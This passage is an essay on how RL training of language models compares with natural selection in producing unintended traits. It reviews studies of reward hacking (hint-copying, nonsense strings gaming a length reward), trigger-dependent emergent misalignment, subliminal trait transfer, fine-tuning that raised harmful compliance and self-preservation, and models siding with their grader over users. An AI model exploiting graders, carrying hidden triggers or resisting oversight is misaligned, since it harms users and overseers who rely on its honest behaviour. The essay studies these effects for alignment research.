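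Soubki and colleagues present this as hitchhiking, but I think it is better described as selection for following hints. With four options, guessing scores 25 per cent, and copying a hint that is right half the time scores 50 per cent. Copying is therefore a good strategy for any model that can't yet get half the arithmetic questions right, and it earns rewards by producing correct answers. The habit didn't develop when hints were right 25 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. The reward function doesn't refer to hints, which satisfies the researchers' definition, but it doesn't refer to multiplication either. The habit resembles the human taste for sugar, which was useful until diets changed.

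The second experiment examined the internal activity of the model Qwen3.5-2B-Base during 20 updates on school mathematics problems. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break this activity into 32,768 features and tracked 15 of them: five that were initially associated with correct answers, five with wrong answers, and five with neither. They trained only the layers after the point of measurement, so a feature's score for a given text could not change, and the transmission term was zero.

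Generally, features that went with correct answers became more active and features that went with wrong answers became less active, with both changes levelling off after three to five updates. For these ten features, the estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When the researchers trained every layer instead, selection and changes inside the model sometimes pushed a feature's activity in opposite directions. One feature's activity fell by about 0.05 over the first three updates, because selection raised it by about 0.10 while changes inside the model lowered it by about 0.15.

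It is unclear whether any of these features is a byproduct, because a feature that accompanies correct answers may be part of how the model calculates them. Switching the feature off and checking whether accuracy falls would test this better than measuring the feature's correlation with reward.

The close fit is also less surprising than it looks, because ω can't be calculated without the updated model, and once both models are available the equation is true by definition. The experiments show that about 500 to 1,000 sampled answers are usually enough to estimate ω. Soubki and colleagues say that the equation accounts for changes between two saved versions of a model but doesn't forecast them. In the worked example, predicting the next step would require knowing whether the trait will still appear in 80 per cent of correct outputs and 40 per cent of incorrect ones. To counter an unwanted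 trait, they suggest subtracting a penalty for it from the reward, which is the RL counterpart of adding a target at x′.

### Evolutionary search compared with gradient training

If assigning credit to each parameter limits byproducts, gradient training should produce fewer of them than an evolutionary method on the same task. An older theoretical result seems to imply that any difference would be small. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyses a program that adds a small random number to every parameter of a network. The program keeps any change that lowers the loss. If a change raises the loss by ΔU, the program keeps it with probability e^(−βΔU), so a larger β makes it reject more of these changes. As the mutations shrink towards zero, the average of many runs follows gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2, where σ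 is the typical size of a mutation.

The result covers a single network, and according to the paper, more complicated evolutionary schemes don't reduce to simple gradient descent. The result also describes averages, while each run contains random noise. A parameter with no effect on the loss may drift up in one run and down in the next, so each run changes it even though its average change is zero.

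Qiu and colleagues used evolution strategies, an evolutionary method, to train language models with billions of parameters. The method makes 30 copies of a model and randomly changes all the parameters of each. It then scores the copies and moves the original towards the changes in the copies that scored above average. The score applies to a copy's whole set of changes, so useless changes get credit along with useful ones, though averaging over the copies cancels some of this. The method is far from natural selection, since it merges all the copies back into one model at every step.

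Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a common form of RL that judges each answer against other answers to the same prompt. One task rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for answers as short as the shortest correct one, without checking whether they were correct. GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless the researchers penalized the model enough for departing from its original version. Evolution strategies never did, even without such a penalty. The nonsense was a side effect of rewarding short answers, and here it arose under gradient training. Qiu and colleagues suggest that RL has more chances to find a loophole because it adds randomness at every token, while evolution strategies favour solutions that still score well when the model's parameters change slightly.

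Later comparisons were less favourable to evolution strategies. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, Qiu and colleagues reported 37.3 per cent accuracy for evolution strategies and at most 14.8 per cent for GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. With the same model, Abdi and colleagues got 53.0 per cent for evolution strategies and 56.4 per cent for GRPO, so the earlier gap may have come from how each team set up its training. They also tested the model on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning that was not part of the training. Performance on HellaSwag stayed stable under GRPO, but under evolution strategies it fell by about 10 per cent from its peak and kept falling after the model had stopped improving at Countdown.

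Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, offer the explanation that evolution strategies drift at random in directions that don't affect the reward, while an idealized gradient method stays where it started in those directions. They predict that this drift covers a distance of about α√(Td/N), where α is the step size, T the number of steps, d the number of parameters and N the number of copies. With 100 steps, 30 copies, a step size of 0.00075 and about 4 billion parameters, the formula gives 87. They measured a distance of 87.3 after the first task, compared with 1.0 for GRPO.

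They trained the model on four tasks in a row, with similar accuracy under both methods, and found these differences by the end:

| | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Distance moved by the parameters | 173 | 1.84 |
| Parameters left almost unchanged | 2.1% | 87.7% |
| Change in outputs on other tasks, relative to the trained task | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | −3.7 points | +0.8 points |
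| Instruction-following test (IFEval) | +2.2 points | −1.3 points |

The first two rows strongly support the critics' claim about parameters, but the evidence on behaviour is weaker. The ratio of 0.53 comes from three runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.41, and GRPO did worse on instruction-following. GRPO also changed the model's behaviour on untrained tasks, by roughly a quarter as much as on the trained task.

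Hoy and colleagues then moved each trained model's parameters further in the direction training had taken them. Over the same distance, general abilities declined faster along GRPO's direction than along the evolutionary method's direction or a random one. Gradient training changes the parameters much less than evolutionary training does, but it changes ones that matter for the task, and other abilities use some of them too.

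## Constraints on what can be learned, and the strength of selection

Which abilities share parameters depends on how a model is built and what it learned earlier. The equivalent in organisms is a developmental constraint, a term that John Maynard Smith and colleagues defined in 1985. Centipedes, for example, may have 15 pairs of legs or more than 100, but the number of pairs is almost always odd. Selection can't favour 16 pairs, however useful they might be, if no centipede grows them.

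A neural network has no embryo or body plan. None of its layers had to form before the others, and gradient descent can change any parameter at any step. The critics therefore argue that a network comes close to meeting Gould and Lewontin's condition that each part can be tuned separately.

But the 1985 definition covers biases as well as limits, and embryonic development is only one source of bias. A network's architecture, starting parameters and pretraining all make some behaviours easier to learn than others. Even if training can adjust every parameter, it may not be able to adjust every behaviour separately, as the two-parameter model showed.

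### What a network has instead of an embryo

RL can reward a behavior only if the model tries it. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company wanted its language model Beam to decline factual questions it couldn't answer, but the model rarely declined anything at first, so RL had almost nothing to reinforce. Reflection AI therefore trained Beam to imitate a set of examples, about two thirds of which were refusals to answer, before starting RL. A centipede breeder can't use examples to introduce a missing trait before selecting for it.

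The starting point also affects how quickly a model responds to RL. Reflection AI rewrote the reasoning in some of its example conversations to make it shorter and less formulaic. This made no difference to Beam's conversation scores before RL, but the version trained on the rewritten examples improved much faster under the same RL procedure. Earlier RL training also shapes which goals an agent pursues in unfamiliar environments. To study this, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, put agents through more than 100 different sequences of training and tested them in over 250 such environments.

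In 2023 Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues tested how much a network's ability to generalize depends on gradient descent. They drew random parameters for small image classifiers until a draw fit a small set of training images. These networks classified new images about as well as networks that gradient descent had trained to a similar loss. This suggests that the architecture accounts for much of the generalization, because most of the parameter settings that fit the training data also work on new data. If so, the choice between gradient descent and an evolutionary search matters less than either side of the dispute assumes.

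The experiment can't be repeated at the scale of a language model. If random networks guess between two labels, finding one that labels 30 images correctly takes about a billion draws. Pretraining makes random search much more practical. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that parameter settings suited to many different tasks lie close together around those of a pretrained model. Its training method changes the parameters at random, keeps the changes that work, and combines the predictions of the resulting models. But accuracy is only part of the question, because Hoy and colleagues found that two optimizers with similar accuracy had different side effects.

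### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that what a model learns from data can depend heavily on whether it shares a starting point with the model that produced the data. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then filtered the sequences and trained a "student" model on 10,000 of them. The student developed a preference for owls too, although the sequences never mentioned them. In their experiments this effect, which they call subliminal learning, required the teacher and student to share a base model or to have base models that behaved alike.

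The two-parameter model shows how this could work. Let x be a request for numbers, with φ(x) = (1, 1), and let x′ be a question about animals, with φ(x′) = (1, 0). An output of 1 at x′ means "owl". Training the teacher on x′ moves its parameters from (0, 0) to (1, 0), which also changes its output at x from 0 to 1. A student that starts at (0, 0) and learns to copy the output at x ends at (0.5, 0.5). Its output at x′ is then 0.5, so training on numbers alone has given it half of the teacher's shift toward "owl". In a student with a different structure, where φ(x′) = (1, −1), the same training gives an output at x′ of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

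In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extended the experiment to ten generations of the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each generation was a fresh copy of the base model, trained only on numbers produced by the generation before. They ran three such chains. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer to 20 questions about animals. The rate fell to 55.6 per cent in the first students and 21.1 per cent in the tenth generation, while the base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. These rates may not be typical, because the researchers chose two of the three teachers based on how much of their output passed the filter.

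When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt (the standing instructions given before a conversation), the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but its internal activity was still shifted in the teachers' direction on every question. A byproduct can therefore remain in a model even when a test of behaviour no longer detects it.

Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. Many experiments, including Vo's, use low-rank training, which adjusts a small add-on instead of the whole network. According to Vo and colleagues, Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained every parameter, and they consider it an artifact of the low-rank method. This is good evidence for the critics, because developers impose the low-rank constraint, and lifting it removed the byproduct. However, Aden-Ali and colleagues passed a trait between different architectures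 by using ordinary text instead of numbers.

### Training one trait and changing others

Jan Betley and colleagues found a more worrying side effect, which they named emergent misalignment. They trained models to write code with security flaws, and the models began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code. When the training data included flawed code only after a particular trigger, the models misbehaved on other subjects only when the trigger was present.

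Two teams, one led by Daniel Tan and the other by Nevan Wichers, reduced such effects by rewriting the training prompts to ask explicitly for the bad behaviour. They think the request makes the behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model less. Suppose a model chooses between flawed and sound code, and gives the flawed code a probability of 0.1 when the prompt doesn't ask for it and 0.9 when it does. When the model is trained on the flawed code, the gradient on the log-odds of that code is 1 − p, where p is its probability, so the request cuts the gradient from 0.9 to 0.1. A developer can therefore weaken a side effect without changing the answers the model learns from.

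Side effects also occur in ordinary product training. Reflection AI trained Beam on tasks in which it had to ask a simulated user for missing information, and Beam began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations. The company reduced this by adding two graders, one that penalized unnecessary content and one that penalized withholding an answer.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured such side effects systematically. They chose 24 propensities, including cooperation, risk-taking and power-seeking, and increased each one separately in three language models. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers, here 50 per propensity. They also used RL and put instructions or examples in the prompt, though not every method suited every model. After each change, another model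 scored the results on all 24 propensities.

Across all the methods, the other traits typically shifted by about a quarter as much as the target trait. Some of these shifts were unwelcome. On the researchers' scale, fine-tuning models to cooperate raised their willingness to comply with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations, and fine-tuning them to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10.

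The researchers then tested ways of forecasting the shifts from SFT. They scored each by its rank correlation with the results, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship:

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| Instructions in the prompt, same model | 0.58 |
| Average effect of training on other traits | 0.58 |
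| Claude Opus 5.5, about the best of its forecasts | 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The models' predictions about themselves | 0.24 |
| The effect in the reverse direction | 0.18 |

People outside the team did no better. The best outside entry in a public contest scored 0.36 out of a possible 0.85, or 0.28 if its 672 blank predictions counted as forecasts of no change (megasilverfist, 2026, *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)*). As with brain size in mice, the best forecast came from measurements, here of similar models.

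The average effect predicts well because much of the change had little to do with the target trait. Qwen3.5-9B drifted towards its base model, the version from before its assistant training. Even fine-tuning on neutral examples shifted its traits by about half the size of the usual side effects. One interpretation is that almost any further training undoes some of the earlier training.

The last row of the table counts against a simple application of the overlap formula. The overlap between two outputs is the same in both directions, so if training on cooperation raises compliance, training equally hard on compliance should raise cooperation. That prediction held fairly well for RL, with a correlation of 0.56, but poorly for SFT. A likely reason is that example answers teach several things at once, since an answer written to show cooperation also has a tone and a level of confidence. Hunter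 and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of such cues from those of training itself, and they ran each combination only once.

### What stronger selection means

The critics also say that training selects more strongly than evolution. This could mean that training makes more updates, that each update carries more information, or that training removes traits that do too little harm for evolution to remove.

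The gap in number of trials between RL and human evolution is smaller than it looks. Beam produced over 100 million scored answers in four weeks of RL. *Homo sapiens* has had about 12,000 generations in 300,000 years, which comes to 120 million lives at 10,000 breeding individuals per generation. The big difference is speed, which Pope also emphasizes with figures on brains and genes.

The amount of information available per update depends on the kind of training. Beam's pretraining used 23.8 trillion tokens from a vocabulary of about 152,000, and each token can provide up to 17 bits of information, though usually far less. In RL, a pass-or-fail grade provides at most one bit for a whole answer.

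Evolution also makes good use of the information it gets. McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, start from a result that the geneticist Motoo Kimura published in 1961. Suppose one bacterium in 1,024 carries a variant that makes it multiply by w each generation, where w is more than 1, while the others merely replace themselves. After T generations, the population has grown by a factor of:

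(1/1,024) × wᵀ + 1,023/1,024

A population of only carriers would have grown by a factor of wᵀ, so once the variant has taken over, the mixed population is about 1,024 times smaller than it could have been. Picking out one type in 1,024 takes 10 bits of information, so the population loses a factor of two in growth for each bit. A larger w speeds up the process but doesn't change the total loss.

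McGee and colleagues found that Kimura's model didn't fit their experiments with *E. coli*. They replaced his measure of cost with regret, which compares a lineage's growth with that of a fixed mix of types facing the same environments. They proved that selection can't gain more information than its regret. They showed that selection is asymptotically optimal for the basic problem that evolving populations face, and more efficient than comparable processes in complex environments. These results undermine the idea that evolution is a wasteful optimizer, but evolution still isn't as strong as gradient descent, which also calculates which way to move each parameter.

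### Traits with small costs

Natural selection is weakest against traits that are only slightly harmful, because chance can spread the gene variants behind them, especially in small populations. Biologists call such chance changes genetic drift. They describe the strength of drift with the effective population size, which is the size of an idealized population that would drift equally fast.

Consider a species with two copies of each gene and an effective population size N of 10,000. Suppose each copy of a new variant reduces its carrier's reproduction by a fraction s. Compared with a harmless variant, its chance of eventually taking over the population is:

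x/(eˣ − 1), where x = 4Ns

If a variant reduces fitness by 1 part in 200,000, x is 0.2 and the variant spreads to the whole population 90 per cent as often as a harmless one. This falls to 31 per cent for a reduction of 1 in 20,000, and to about 4 in 100 million for 1 in 2,000. Reductions well below 1 in 20,000 therefore make almost no difference to how often a variant spreads to the whole population.

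AI training involves luck too, because each batch is a random sample. Suppose a habit raises the loss slightly, which pushes a parameter down by an average of one unit per step, while random variation between batches moves it up or down by about 1,000 units per step. After T steps, the steady push adds up to T units and the random movement to about 1,000√T. The two are equal after a million steps, and beyond that the push is larger. Longer runs and larger batches can therefore remove habits that raise the loss by smaller amounts. Gradient descent can also reverse an unlucky change later, while a population that has lost the better variant can regain it only through a new mutation or an immigrant that carries it.

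So the critics are probably right that training can eliminate some slightly harmful traits that evolution would leave in place. But it can do so only if the harm raises the loss or lowers the reward.

### How stronger selection affects byproducts

Suppose three habits each appear in 20 per cent of a model's answers. One lowers the reward, one doesn't affect it, and one tends to accompany good answers. Let each update change the log-odds of these habits by −0.1, 0 and +0.1 respectively. After 20 updates, their frequencies are:

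| Habit | Original strength | Twice the strength |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the reward | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| No effect | 20% | 20% |
| Accompanies good answers | 65% | 93% |

Stronger selection removes the costly habit, has no effect on the neutral one, and makes the third nearly universal. The third habit could be trait hitchhiking, which Soubki and colleagues suggest is another way emergent misalignment can arise.

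Reflection AI used similar mathematics to forecast its own training. For a behaviour that appears in a fraction π of answers, its equation for the log-odds L is:

dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π)

Here g is how far the behaviour's rewards exceed those of the alternatives, in standard deviations, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. The company estimated the constant from one completed run and measured g and π before RL began, using a few dozen groups of scored answers. A related equation for the reward itself predicted the gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for forecasts based only on the best of several attempts. The equation for behaviours also predicted whether particular misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different reward functions. These forecasts had an advantage over those in the propensity study, because Reflection AI could measure how each behaviour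 related to the reward.

The factor π(1 − π) means that rare behaviours change slowly. Under natural selection with constant fitnesses, reducing a trait from 10 to 1 per cent takes about as long as reducing it from 1 to 0.1 per cent. Under Reflection AI's equation, if g stays the same, the second reduction takes about 9.5 times as long. The grader has few chances to penalize a model that seldom misbehaves. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* similarly describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which RL can amplify differences in a model's starting behaviour.

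### Varied training and reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers checked the framework on several RL pipelines and models. They predict that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across environments, such as working out what the grader rewards and doing that. The common practice of training models on many kinds of task might therefore weed out habits that accompany success in only one of them, but could also make this strategy more common.

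A simplified calculation shows how training on more tasks can favor general reward-seeking over task-specific habits. Suppose a model can succeed at each task either through a habit specific to that task or through reward-seeking, which starts out 1,000 times less common. Training consists of 1,000 updates, each of which multiplies the weight of both strategies for that task by 1.01. With one task, both strategies get every update, so the odds stay at 1 to 1,000. With the updates split evenly across ten tasks, each habit gets only 100, while reward-seeking still gets all 1,000. This multiplies the odds by 1.01⁹⁰⁰, or about 7,700, making reward-seeking nearly eight times as common as each habit. The calculation overstates the effect, since a rare strategy produces few answers for training to reinforce. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with another toy model, in which enough variety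 allows reward-seeking to become dominant even from a very low starting probability.

Reward-seeking of this kind wouldn't be a byproduct in Sober's sense, because it would spread by earning reward. It would still be an unintended result of training, and stronger selection would make it spread faster.

The experimental evidence is mixed on whether RL makes a model more inclined to please its grader. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of an RL run and used synthetic documents to teach each one that its grader and some other authority, such as its users, wanted different things. The later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RL, and found no such effect. Neither experiment isolates the effect of task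 variety, which would require training the same model on different numbers of tasks with the same total computing power.
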